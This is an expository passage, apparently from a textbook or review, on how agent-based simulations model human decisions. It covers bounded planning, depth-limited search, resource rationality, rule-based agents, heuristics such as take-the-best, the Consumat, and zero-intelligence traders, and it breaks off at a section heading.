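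Some environments fix the order in which options appear. A house seller, for example, may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Simon showed how to calculate the seller's best aspiration level, the lowest acceptable offer, by working backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be anywhere from £100,000 to £200,000, and the seller must sell by the third. The seller has to take the third day's offer, which is £150,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. A seller who reaches the second day and follows that rule gets £162,500 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below that.

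Here the satisficer does as well as any planner could, but only if it knows the odds of every future offer. Simon thought real sellers rarely know these odds, and instead start with a high price, watch the offers that come in, and adjust.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A second way to limit a planner is to shorten its foresight. In *depth-limited search*, the agent works out the consequences of its actions for a fixed number of steps and then estimates how good the resulting situation is. Simon suggested something similar for chess players, who could stop at a planning horizon and judge their position there. Bellman's equation needs only a small change:

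$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[u(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=g(s)$$

Here n is the number of steps the agent still has to look ahead, and g is its estimate of everything beyond them. With ten options at every step, the agent has to compare 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead and ten billion to look ten steps ahead.

Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar town looks two junctions ahead and estimates the rest of the trip at two minutes per kilometre. One road takes 4 minutes to the second junction and leaves 5 kilometres, for an estimated total of 14 minutes. The other takes 7 minutes and leaves 4 kilometres, for an estimated total of 15. The driver takes the 14-minute route, which then meets a river and requires a 12-minute detour. Looking one junction further would have prevented the mistake.

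A better estimate would have the same effect. A driver who knew the town would see that the second junction was on the wrong side of the river and add the detour to the estimate without tracing the route. If the estimate g were exactly right, a planner could always find the best action by looking one step ahead. A good choice alone therefore doesn't show whether someone looked far ahead or recognised a good situation.

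### Do better players look further ahead?

Psychologists have argued over this mainly with evidence from chess. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) discusses the theory that experts owe much of their skill to recognising familiar groups of pieces. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains that players store these groups in memory with the moves that usually suit them. De Groot found that top players looked no further ahead than weaker ones, but even his weaker players were strong. Later studies with a wider range of players found that better players searched more.

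Chess is too complicated for researchers to predict an individual's moves well. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row. This game still has about 12 million billion positions.

Their model scores a position by counting simple features, such as two or three pieces in a line. It then extends the most promising line of play by one move, assumes the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, updates its scores and repeats. It drops lines that score badly. To make human-like mistakes, it also adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some features on every move.

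The researchers recorded the moves of forty people playing one another. When fitted to some of a person's moves, the model predicted about 41% of the others exactly, far more than picking open squares at random would. In a separate test, people chose between two moves, and the model predicted their choice 59% of the time. This is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the researchers had deliberately picked positions where the choice was hard to predict. The model also fit other evidence fairly well. People tended to take longer when the model searched for longer (a correlation of 0.35), and the squares it searched resembled those that people looked at (0.54). These results give some reason to think that the players really were searching, and not just behaving as if they were.

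Thirty people then played over five sessions. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play for both sides, according to the fitted model. Depth grew by about one move from the first session to the last, and players overlooked fewer features. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. The researchers credited 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Players did not get better at weighing the features they noticed. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, depth increased by a similar amount over 100 games. Their weighing of features also improved, from a lower starting point.

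A modeller can rely on the finding that practice extends foresight, but not on the figure of five moves. The fitted models looked four to six moves ahead, further than players reported or earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people plan the later moves only loosely. Their model also often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and adding a sensible stopping rule lowers the estimated depth.

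In another experiment, participants had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

In their published comment *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search, and point out that the game is relatively simple. A simple game has few patterns for an expert to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess or Go, where the important features are less obvious. They also found that better players were more accurate at reconstructing the features that their model uses to score a position. If players recognise those features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time, so pattern recognition may allow them to look further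 ahead.

### Playing a game for the first time

Most people in a simulated town are not experts at the choice they face, and some face it for the first time. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. In some, for example, the second player placed two pieces on the first turn, and in others, completing a line meant losing.

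In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game, looked at an empty board, and judged how likely a draw was and who would probably win if it wasn't a draw. Collins and colleagues combined the answers into an expected payoff for the first player and compared these judgements with those of a model that looks only one move ahead. The model scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then chooses by the softmax rule. To judge a game, it simulates about six games against itself.

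| Model | Variance in people's payoff judgements explained |
|---|---:|
| One-step planner | 81% |
| Expert model, looking about five moves ahead | 65% |
| One-step planner that always takes its top-scoring move | 53% |
| Random play | 47% |

People disagree with one another, so no model could have explained much more than 82%. Random play reaches 47%, presumably because some rules favour one side however badly both sides play. The expert model is a more informative comparison because it plays better and needs about 500 times as many evaluations of the board, yet matches people less well.

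The one-step planner looks one step ahead to choose each move, but to judge a game it simulates many moves in a row, often to the end. A person can therefore have a rough idea of where something will lead without comparing the possible ways of getting there.

A further 302 people played some of the games against each other, making nearly 10,000 moves. Typically, the one-step planner assigned about 1.7 times as much probability to the move a person made as the expert model did, and about twice as much as a random guess would. Much of what beginners do remains unpredictable even with the best of these models. The one-step planner was the best model in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some of the games in which completing a line loses. Deeper search did about as well as the one-step planner towards the end of a game, when there were fewer moves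 to consider.

Practice probably explains only part of the gap between one step for beginners and four to six for van Opheusden's players, because five sessions of practice added only about one move. The rest probably comes from differences between the models, such as how they score a position and when they stop searching. Both studies also gave people explicit rules, a clear goal and a reason to think, so the results describe how people plan when a task calls for it and don't show how often people plan in everyday life.

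### Where people stop looking

The planners described so far look about equally far ahead along every course of action. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) found in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that people instead tend to stop thinking about a course of action when they come to a large loss. Participants moved between six boxes by pressing one of two buttons, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. They had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves.

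One three-move sequence included a loss of 140 and a gain of 140, and totalled −20. Another also totalled −20 but had no large loss, and people reliably chose it, which did not lower their total. For another group, the large loss was only 70, so the first sequence totalled +50 and was clearly better. People in this group could choose it when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain that followed.

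Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, because the person cuts off a branch of the decision tree. It differs from loss aversion because a loss-averse planner might count the loss of 70 as if it were 120 but still counts the gain that follows, so a large enough gain will outweigh the loss, while a planner who prunes never considers the gain. Someone who prunes might turn down a job that begins with a pay cut without considering what it would pay in three years.

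A model that looked all the way to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of people's choices, and the best model predicted 91%. Pruning accounts for only part of the improvement, because the best model also assumed that people have a general tendency to stop looking ahead and are attracted to boxes that had usually been profitable. That attraction explains a mistake people made at one box, where one button lost 20 but reached a box that often led to a large win, and the other button gained 20. With only one move left, people could not reach the large win, but they still chose the loss about 40% of the time.

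A planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs some way to value what comes after those steps. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people plan a few steps and, for the rest, use stored values of the kind a model-free learner acquires. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, report that Keramati's team found that people adjust the mix of planning and habit to the time available.

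The number of steps planned can change the commuter's choice. The alternative road takes 10 minutes to the river. Before the bridge opened, the rest of the trip took another 35, so the stored value of being at the river is −35. A commuter who plans only as far as the river adds −10 and −35, gets −45, and stays on the usual road despite having heard about the bridge. A commuter who plans one step further replaces the −35 with −14, gets −24, and switches. On this account, habit and planning are two ends of a scale, with no planned steps at one end and a plan for the whole journey at the other. Someone in a hurry would plan fewer steps and rely more on habit.

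### Charging for thought

The models above impose limits on the planner. *Resource rationality* tries to derive those limits from the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths define the best procedure for a decision as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of running it:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big\{E[u(\text{result of }h)]-E[\text{cost of running }h]\Big\}$$

H is the set of procedures a person's brain can carry out, and h is one of them, such as comparing every option, taking the first one that is good enough, or doing the same as yesterday. The cost includes the time and mental effort the person could have spent on something else.

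In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) give the example of being asked whether a long number is prime. You win $1,000 if you answer correctly, lose $1,000 if you answer incorrectly, and get $1 if you pass. A planner with unlimited computation would never pass, because it could work out the answer. Most people without a computer would take the dollar.

The same idea can explain why first impressions last. If each new piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, it makes sense to stop once you are fairly sure. Two people with slightly different initial opinions may start reading the same series of reports, stop at different points, and end up convinced of opposite things.

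Habit fits this scheme because repeating an action that worked before takes almost no computation. Lieder and Griffiths argue that anyone with a limited brain may need to rely on habit to some extent. The planner with the highest utility when the effort of thinking is ignored may do worse than someone who acts from habit once that effort is counted.

The theory also makes testable predictions. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best procedure for choosing among gambles when little is at stake and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. It found a previously undescribed procedure, in which a person looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely case and takes the first one that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this procedure in such choices. Predicting a new behavior is better evidence for the theory than explaining a bias that psychologists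 already knew about. However, people fall short of the ideal. In one set of planning problems, they achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and agreed with the ideal strategy about what to think about next only 55% of the time.

### Is it worth rethinking the route?

Suppose it takes the commuter 20 minutes to look up the new road, compare the times and work out where to turn. The bridge saves 6 minutes a day, so by the fourth morning the commuter has saved more time than the planning took. Over a year of 250 working days, the saving comes to 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. Staying on the old road for a year would be justified only if a minute of thinking were as unpleasant as 75 minutes of driving.

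For someone who hasn't heard about the bridge, spending 20 minutes looking for a better road is worthwhile only if the chance of finding one is more than about 1.3%, which is the 20 minutes divided by the 1,500 minutes a better road would save in a year. On most mornings the chance is far lower, so it makes sense to drive to work without thinking about the route.

We can also work out how often the commuter should check. A 20-minute review of the route every T working days takes an average of 20/T minutes a day. Suppose a road that saves 6 minutes a day opens about once in ten years, or 2,500 working days. The commuter will miss it for T/2 days on average, which wastes an average of 6 × (T/2)/2,500 minutes a day. The total time lost is lowest when T is about 129, so the best policy is to review the route roughly twice a year and act out of habit in between.

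The effort of thinking can therefore explain why a commuter takes a few months to discover a bridge that opened without notice, but not why someone who has heard about the bridge, believes the report and wants to save time still takes the old road a year later. That person may expect the bridge to fill up with traffic, may like the old road, or may intend every evening to try the bridge and then turn off at the familiar junction in the morning.

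### Does deciding how much to think take too much thought?

Solving the formula for the best procedure looks like a harder planning problem than the original. To know whether 20 minutes of thought is worthwhile, the commuter needs to know what the thought will reveal. Simon wrote in 1955 that we could speak of the optimal amount of persistence if people knew the cost of searching and could measure it in the same units as the payoff, but that in general they don't know it. Halpern and colleagues face the same problem, since their agent can't choose the best algorithm without knowing how long each one will run. They instead give the agent beliefs about running times, which makes the model more realistic, but the agent must still compare algorithms.

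*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the paradox for people who simplify a problem before solving it. To know exactly how much worse a simplification would make their solution, they have to solve the full problem and compare. Finding the best simplification therefore takes more work than just solving the full problem.

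Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved the formula already, and the person just runs the resulting procedure. When people do have to choose between procedures, they use further rules of thumb, which are also imperfect, so a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think for too long. Resource-rationality depends on how well the procedure performs on average across the situations in a person's life.

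This reply stops the regress, because the process that selects a procedure needn't be deliberation. But it doesn't show that the process selects good procedures, since Rich and colleagues' proof of intractability also applies to evolution. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits and that nobody should expect people's procedures to be perfect. As with Friedman's defence of planning models, the assumption that people use a near-optimal procedure is safest where they have had plenty of practice and clear feedback.

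Chen and colleagues propose an alternative model in which a person simplifies a maze while planning a route through it, without ever searching for the best simplification. The person starts with an almost empty mental picture of the maze and imagines moving towards the goal. At each step, they check the area around their imagined position. If a wall is in the way, they add it to the picture and change course. They gradually forget walls that no longer matter.

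They tested this on data from earlier experiments in which walls stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. In two experiments, the model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with their behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model that computes the most useful set of walls. The two models were almost equal in predicting which walls people remembered, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

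In these mazes the planner can check its surroundings at any moment, which someone planning a journey at the breakfast table cannot do. If people nevertheless plan journeys this way, the model suggests why the commuter might stay on the old road. The commuter imagines the usual drive, meets no obstacle and stops planning. The bridge is far from the imagined route, so the commuter doesn't consider it, but would mention it if asked.

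### Can adjustable costs explain anything?

If people ignore a useful fact, a modeller can easily say that attending to it took too much effort, just as a modeller who is free to choose utilities can say that people liked whatever they did. In comments published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford complained that researchers had no principled way to choose their assumptions about this effort, and that different studies made very different ones. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that the theory predicts little about how people decide, and gave everyday failures of memory as examples.

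Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers have to base the costs on evidence or test them. They add that resource rationality is a method for generating hypotheses about how people think, and that its success would not prove people rational. In reply to Davis and Marcus, they argue that single mistakes can't refute a claim about average performance, and that human memory may be better suited to the problems our ancestors faced than to remembering ten-digit numbers.

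The first answer is sound, but the last one gives the modeller something else to adjust. A procedure that looks wasteful today may have been ideal in some past environment, and few people can check. Lieder and Griffiths concede that identifying people's mental limits is difficult, because poor performance may come from a limit, a bad strategy or both. Modellers can work out the limit by assuming that the strategy is the best available, but the same data can't then test that assumption.

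Results can contradict the theory if researchers decide in advance how much weight it gives to time and mental effort. In experiments on perception, people earn points for judging whether more dots are moving left or right, and the best policy balances accuracy against the number of judgements they can fit in. Researchers can calculate that policy, and people wait longer before answering than they would if they followed it. A modeller could explain the difference by adding a dislike of making mistakes, but, like a fondness for the old road, that addition would also have to predict something else. For commuters, a modeller could estimate the weight given to mental effort from how long people spend comparing electricity tariffs for a given saving.

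## How do rule-based agents represent routine, and what do they give up?

A rule-based agent acts on if-then rules, such as "if it is a workday morning, take the usual road". The modeller writes the routine directly into the agent, so the agent needn't predict or judge outcomes, as even a planner with limits does.

The classic design is the *production system*, which artificial intelligence researchers began using in the 1970s. It has a list of rules, a working memory that holds facts about the present situation, and an interpreter that repeats a short cycle:

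1. Compare the conditions of every rule with the facts in working memory.
2. If several rules match, choose one by a fixed method.
3. Carry out that rule's action (programmers say the rule "fires") and update the facts.
4. Stop if the task is finished, and otherwise start again.

Three rules are enough for a simple commuter:

1. If it is a workday morning, take the usual road.
2. If it is a workday morning and the usual road is closed, take the alternative.
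3. If it is a workday morning, the last drive was on the alternative, and it took under 30 minutes, take the alternative.

When several rules match, the interpreter picks the one with the most conditions.

On an ordinary morning, only rule 1 matches. When the bridge opens, the news adds a fact to working memory, but no rule has a condition about the bridge, so rule 1 keeps firing and the commuter never crosses it.

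Then the usual road closes for a day. Rules 1 and 2 both match, but rule 2 has more conditions, so the commuter drives over the bridge in 24 minutes. The next morning the usual road is open again, but rule 3 now matches and overrides rule 1, so the commuter keeps using the bridge as long as the drive stays under 30 minutes. If the same closure had come before the bridge opened, the alternative would have taken 45 minutes and the commuter would have returned to the usual road the next day.

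The commuter ends up on the faster road without comparing the two. The outcome also depends on how the interpreter chooses among matching rules. If it fired the first match on the list, rule 1 would send the commuter to the closed road every morning. Still, a modeller can trace every trip to the rule that caused it, which is a large part of the appeal of these systems.

### Deciding on one good reason

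Some rules describe how a person judges a situation before acting. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews research on *heuristics*, simple decision procedures that ignore part of the available information. One example is a baseball player catching a ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the player behaves as if he had solved differential equations, much as Friedman wrote about the billiards player. Experiments suggest that players use simpler methods. When the ball is already high, a player can fix his gaze on it, start running, and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. This brings him to where the ball will land without his having to calculate the spot. The method fails when the ball has only just left the bat, so the player then needs a slightly different rule.

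*Take-the-best* is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two roads is faster. The person checks yes-or-no cues from highest to lowest *validity*, stops at the first cue that differs between the two, and chooses the one it favours. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it differs between the options. Suppose a driver has compared 20 pairs of roads in which only one road was a dual carriageway, and that road was faster 16 times. The cue's validity is 16/20, or 0.8.

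In this invented example, the driver has to guess which of two unfamiliar roads is faster:

| Cue | Validity | Road A | Road B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Avoids the town centre | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Is a dual carriageway | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Has few traffic lights | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Passes no schools | 0.6 | No | Yes |

The first cue doesn't distinguish between the roads, and the second favours A, so the driver picks A and never considers the lights or the schools. *Tallying*, which counts the cues in favour of each road, favours B by three to two. Adding up the validities also favours B, by 2.2 to 1.7.

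### When does ignoring information help?

According to resource rationality, people use such shortcuts because thinking takes time and effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when gathering and processing it would take no time or effort.

Researchers compared take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 real-world problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression, the standard statistical way to weight and add cues, fitted the first half better than take-the-best did but predicted the second half less well. On average, take-the-best predicted best of the three, although it looked up only 2.4 cues per judgement, against 7.7 for regression and tallying. Experienced decision theorists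 had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The explanation comes from statistics:

$$\text{total error}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

*Bias* is how far a method's average prediction, over many possible samples, lies from the truth. *Variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A flexible method can represent almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but in a small sample it also fits patterns that are due to chance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves to London's daily temperatures in samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the other days.

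Take-the-best keeps variance down by ignoring how cues overlap. For example, twenty pairs of roads can roughly show whether dual carriageways are faster, but they are too few to show how much a dual carriageway matters among roads that also avoid the town centre and have few lights.

Take-the-best doesn't always win. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues, it lost to a version that took account of the cues it had already checked. More data can also favour a more complex method, though it didn't when Brighton compared methods for judging city sizes. Tested only on cities the methods hadn't seen, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. An earlier study had found that neural networks and other flexible methods caught up once they had learned from enough cities, but it tested the methods partly on cities they had already seen.

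These results show that a simple rule can be accurate, but not that people use it. There is some evidence that they do. Experienced retail managers tend to treat a customer who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and this rule identified inactive customers better than a complex statistical model. On unfamiliar problems, a substantial proportion of people wait for two cues that agree instead of stopping at one, so a model in which everyone uses take-the-best would be wrong about some of them. Take-the-best also only predicts which road is faster, so the agent still needs a reason to want the faster road.

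### Herders with three questions

Kennedy and Bassett, in *Implementing a "Fast and Frugal" Cognitive Model within a Computational Social Simulation*, put this kind of heuristic into a model of conflict in East Africa. Each mobile agent is a family with its herd, and it decides every day where to move. In the original version, the agent scored every square kilometre within 10 kilometres, more than 300 in all. Each score was a weighted sum of thirst, hunger, the risk of conflict and the distance to water, with weights the modellers set by hand.

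The new version replaces the formula with three checks in order of urgency. If animals are dying, the family looks for a new watering hole. Otherwise, it flees if there is conflict nearby, goes to its present watering hole if the herd needs water, and grazes the herd if none of these applies. When deciding whether to flee, a herder no longer weighs the danger against the quality of the grass two kilometres away.

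With the formula, herds huddled around the watering hole and made short trips out. When they migrated, they formed lines and moved at two speeds, one kilometre a day if hunger dominated and ten if thirst did. With the questions, the herds made longer loops through good grassland and spread out more as they migrated. Kennedy and Bassett found this behaviour more believable, and so did the anthropologists they consulted.

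That is weak evidence, because they had no data on real herds to compare with either version. They also didn't try adjusting the formula's weights, which might have removed the odd lines. The new agents still make trade-offs. A grazing family balances the amount of vegetation against the distance to it, so the questions only determine which trade-off the family makes that day.

### An agent that repeats until it is dissatisfied

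The herders never plan, and the *Consumat*, a simulated consumer, plans only under certain conditions. *Consumats in a commons dilemma* (Jager, Janssen and Vlek, 1999) develops it from several psychological theories. Two thresholds determine how it decides. It is satisfied if its needs are met above a minimum level, and uncertain if its last result differed from what it expected by more than it can tolerate.

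| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Repeats what it did last time | Imitates a similar agent |
| Dissatisfied | Deliberates over all its options | Inquires what a similar agent does, and copies it if that looks better |

Jager and colleagues call the last process "social comparison", which was renamed "inquiring" in later versions. Deliberation is ordinary planning over a set number of steps.

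Suppose the commuter is satisfied with any drive under 35 minutes, expects each drive to take as long as the last, and becomes uncertain when that expectation is wrong by more than 5 minutes. The bridge opens, but the usual drive still takes 30 minutes, so the commuter repeats it. Then roadworks lengthen the drive to 40 minutes. After the first slow morning, the commuter is dissatisfied and uncertain, and checks which route a similar neighbour takes. If the neighbour uses the bridge, the commuter works out that this would take 24 minutes and switches. If the neighbour is stuck in the same roadworks, the commuter drives the old road again. The second slow drive takes as long as expected, so the commuter is now dissatisfied but certain, deliberates, and finds the bridge.

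Jager and colleagues tested their agents on a problem common to fishing and similar livelihoods, in which harvesting too much destroys the stock. In the simplest version, a single agent chooses how many hours a day to work, from 0 to 16. The stock starts at 2.5 units and grows by 10% a step. At first that growth is 0.25 units, which the agent harvests in four hours. An agent that always deliberated and looked 20 steps ahead settled on about four hours and kept the stock healthy. One that looked a single step ahead worked nine hours and had almost nothing left by the eighth step.

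The researchers then allowed the far-sighted agent to be satisfied. It worked eight hours, met its needs and repeated this until the stock ran out at the seventh step. Nothing prompted it to deliberate until the stock was gone, so its ability to plan made no difference.

In a more realistic version, each hour's catch shrinks as the stock declines. The falling catch made the agent dissatisfied while some stock remained. An agent that looked 20 steps ahead then cut its hours, but one that looked one step ahead worked longer to make up for the poor catch, which reduced the stock further. Habit can do better than such short-sighted planning. The one-step planner ended up worse off than an agent whose standards were so low that it never deliberated and kept working eight hours.

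The Consumat is the clearest design for including both routine and planning in one agent. The agent changes how it decides from one moment to the next, which fits the survey finding that habit scores vary more within a person's week than between people. The agent also keeps a record of what its routine is for. *Consumats on a network*, in the Computational Model Library, applies the Consumat's four decision processes to consumers choosing between products.

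The thresholds have the same weakness as Simon's aspiration levels, since a modeller can adjust them until the agents produce the desired behaviour. In the experiments, greater uncertainty led the agents to harvest more, as it does with people in the laboratory. That match supports the model's overall behaviour but doesn't show that people switch between four processes at two thresholds.

The agent's repetition is also not quite habit as psychologists define it, because it stops as soon as the agent is dissatisfied.

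### What would an agent with real habits need?

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2020), in *Integrating Social Practice Theory in Agent-Based Models*, drew up a list of requirements from research on habits and everyday practices:

- The agent distinguishes habits from intentions, and its intentions aim at something, such as a goal or a value.
- A habit links an action to a part of the context, which may be an object, a place, a time, another activity or another person.
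- The link has a strength that varies by degree.
- Agents differ in how strong their habits are, how strong they can become, how fast they grow, and how much attention the agents pay to a decision.
- The agent can reason about its habits, as people do when they go to the office because they know they will work there.

In a comparison of 11 general-purpose agent models, including belief-desire-intention agents and models built around social norms, only the Consumat had both a habitual and an intentional way of deciding. Its habits ignore context, so to represent someone who drinks coffee at work and tea at home, a modeler has to define a separate set of needs and actions for each place.

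In many of the other models, agents react to their surroundings through plans or rules with conditions, which looks similar to habit. Mercuur and colleagues object that these conditions don't distinguish what makes an action possible from what prompts it. A car in the drive makes driving possible for everyone in the house, but it may prompt only one of them to drive. Modellers also usually fix these reactions in advance and give every agent the same ones, so no agent acquires or loses a habit.

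The review measures the models against a theory, not against behaviour, so a model could fail most of the requirements and still forecast traffic well. Mercuur and colleagues accept that a programmer could reproduce almost any habit in any of these models by adding enough specific plans. They object that such a model would be hard to manage, and that nobody could use it to compare the strength of two habits.

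### What do rules leave out?

The commuter's rules don't explain why rule 3 has a limit of 30 minutes and not 35. Once the utilities and beliefs are fixed, a planner has a best action, but an agent can depart from it in countless ways. Brännström, Kampik and colleagues found in *A Formal Framework for Designing Boundedly Rational Agents* that designers who relax an agent's rationality, for instance by letting emotions alter its decisions, typically do so without a formal account of what they are relaxing. Two modellers who start from the same observation that people are not fully rational can therefore produce quite different agents.

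Planning models face a similar criticism, since modellers also choose the utilities. Kennedy and Bassett describe the weights in their old formula as arbitrary. But a utility commits the modeller to more than a rule does. If a commuter values a saved minute at 20p, that value should hold on every road and at every toll, whereas a 30-minute limit in one rule doesn't constrain the other rules.

Rules are also more likely to conflict as their number grows. Suppose the modeller adds a fourth rule, that the commuter avoids the alternative in icy weather because it crosses a hill. On an icy morning when the usual road is closed, this rule conflicts with the one that sends the commuter to the alternative. Three rules form 3 pairs that could conflict, and thirty form 435. The modeller has to resolve each actual conflict by ranking the rules or writing another one.

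A rule-based agent may have no suitable rule for a new situation. If the council puts a £5 toll on the usual road, the simulated commuter pays it every day without reacting, because none of its rules involve money. A planner that values both time and money at least produces a prediction that researchers can check. Rules fitted to past behaviour can also fail because, as Lucas pointed out, a new policy may change that behaviour.

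All these drawbacks are related to a more basic one. Rule 1 presumably began as a sensible response to two travel times, but it contains only the response. If the commuter's employer moves across town, a commuter following rule 1 still drives to the old office. People do occasionally make this mistake, but they notice it on arrival because they know why they were driving. The modeller also can't use the rules to judge whether the bridge made the commuter better off.

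### Where can better rules come from?

Modellers can respond to the charge of arbitrariness by asking people how they decide. Mercuur (2021), in *Simulating Human Routines*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. Even fairly tolerant households end up in separate neighbourhoods. The model doesn't explain where their tolerance comes from, so several accounts of real segregation remain possible. Mercuur argues that evidence about how people think, including interviews, can narrow these down.

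Interviews are a limited source of rules. Kennedy and Bassett cite Gigerenzer's finding that people say they weigh many factors when their behaviour fits a procedure that considers one at a time. Klein's fire officers often couldn't describe making any choice. Interviews are probably more useful for learning what people know and notice, such as whether they have heard of the bridge, than what procedure they follow.

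Modellers can also extract rules from records of behaviour. The review *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* (2023) sorts methods for doing this by the purpose of the model and reports that decision trees are a common way to turn data into rules. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether it is raining and whether the trip is longer than five kilometres, that ends in a predicted action. People without training can read one, so the agent's behaviour is easy to trace. But trees tend to fit chance patterns in the data, and the modeller has to rebuild them when new data arrive. Take-the-best beat two standard tree-building methods, among others, at judging city sizes.

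Agents can also learn their rules by trial and error during the simulation, as the habit learner did. The modeller then doesn't have to write the rules by hand, but must decide what counts as a reward, which brings back the utility function. With enough practice in a stable world, the agent may come to act much like a planner.

Modellers can also look for a situation in which rival rules lead to different behaviour. Mercuur does this with two theories of how habits break. In one, an old habit fades when a person stops acting on it, while in the other it persists and a new habit has to become stronger. Mercuur's simulations suggest that the theories lead to different behaviour when people try several alternatives to the car, such as cycling and taking the train, instead of just one.

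An invented example shows how this could happen. A driving habit has a strength of 0.8, and someone leaves the car at home for ten days. The habit of using each alternative starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 with each use. If they cycle every day, the cycling habit reaches 0.89, which is stronger than the driving habit whether or not driving has faded. If they alternate between cycling and the train, and unused habits persist, each new habit reaches only 0.67 and driving is still the strongest. If unused habits instead fade by a fifth a day, driving falls to 0.09, while the two alternatives end at about 0.4 and 0.5. An experiment in which some drivers were asked to take up one alternative and others two could help to show which rule is closer to the truth.

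## When does the choice of decision model change a simulation's results?

A modeller who simulates a town may not care why any one commuter takes the bridge, as long as the traffic counts are right. The counts could be right even if the model of individual decisions is wrong, either because individual errors cancel out or because the situation leaves people so little choice that any agent would produce much the same overall pattern. The best-known evidence for the second possibility comes from a simulated market.

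### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that chose their prices at random. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, traces the idea to a course on program trading. Six students acted as buyers and six as sellers in a *double auction*, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer knew only their own value for a unit, and each seller knew only their own cost. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled near that range.

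The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder for one to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote one that was a single line of code. A seller picked any price between the unit's cost and $200, and a buyer picked any price between zero and the unit's value, with every price equally likely. The traders had no memory and did not learn, but twelve of them achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this result.

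Economists call this percentage *allocative efficiency*. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and it costs the seller $40, the gain is $80 whether they trade at $50 or at $110, because the price only determines how they share it.

### Why the market was efficient anyway

Traders can waste possible gains by trading at a loss, by failing to agree on a price, or by letting the wrong people trade. The limits on the random prices prevent trades at a loss, and repeated bidding reduces failures to agree. Suppose a buyer values a unit at £100, the seller can supply it at no cost, and both name random prices between £0 and £100. The bid reaches the ask half the time, so a single round loses half the possible gain on average. With more rounds, they eventually trade.

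The rule that the highest bid wins limits the third kind of waste. Suppose the seller accepts the best bid, and many other buyers value the unit at £50. The best of their random bids will be close to £50, and the buyer who values the unit at £100 will beat it half the time. Otherwise the unit goes to someone who values it at £50 less, so the average loss is £25, which is the worst case. The average loss falls to £9 if the others value the unit at £90, because they win 90% of the time but each win wastes only £10. It is also £9 if they value it at £10, because each win wastes £90 but they win only 10% of the time.

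Sunder reports that expected efficiency can't fall below 75% under this rule, and that letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81%. None of the traders weighs the chance of winning against the size of the gain. They don't even act as if they maximised something, which Friedman's defence of planning models requires of people.

### What random traders get wrong

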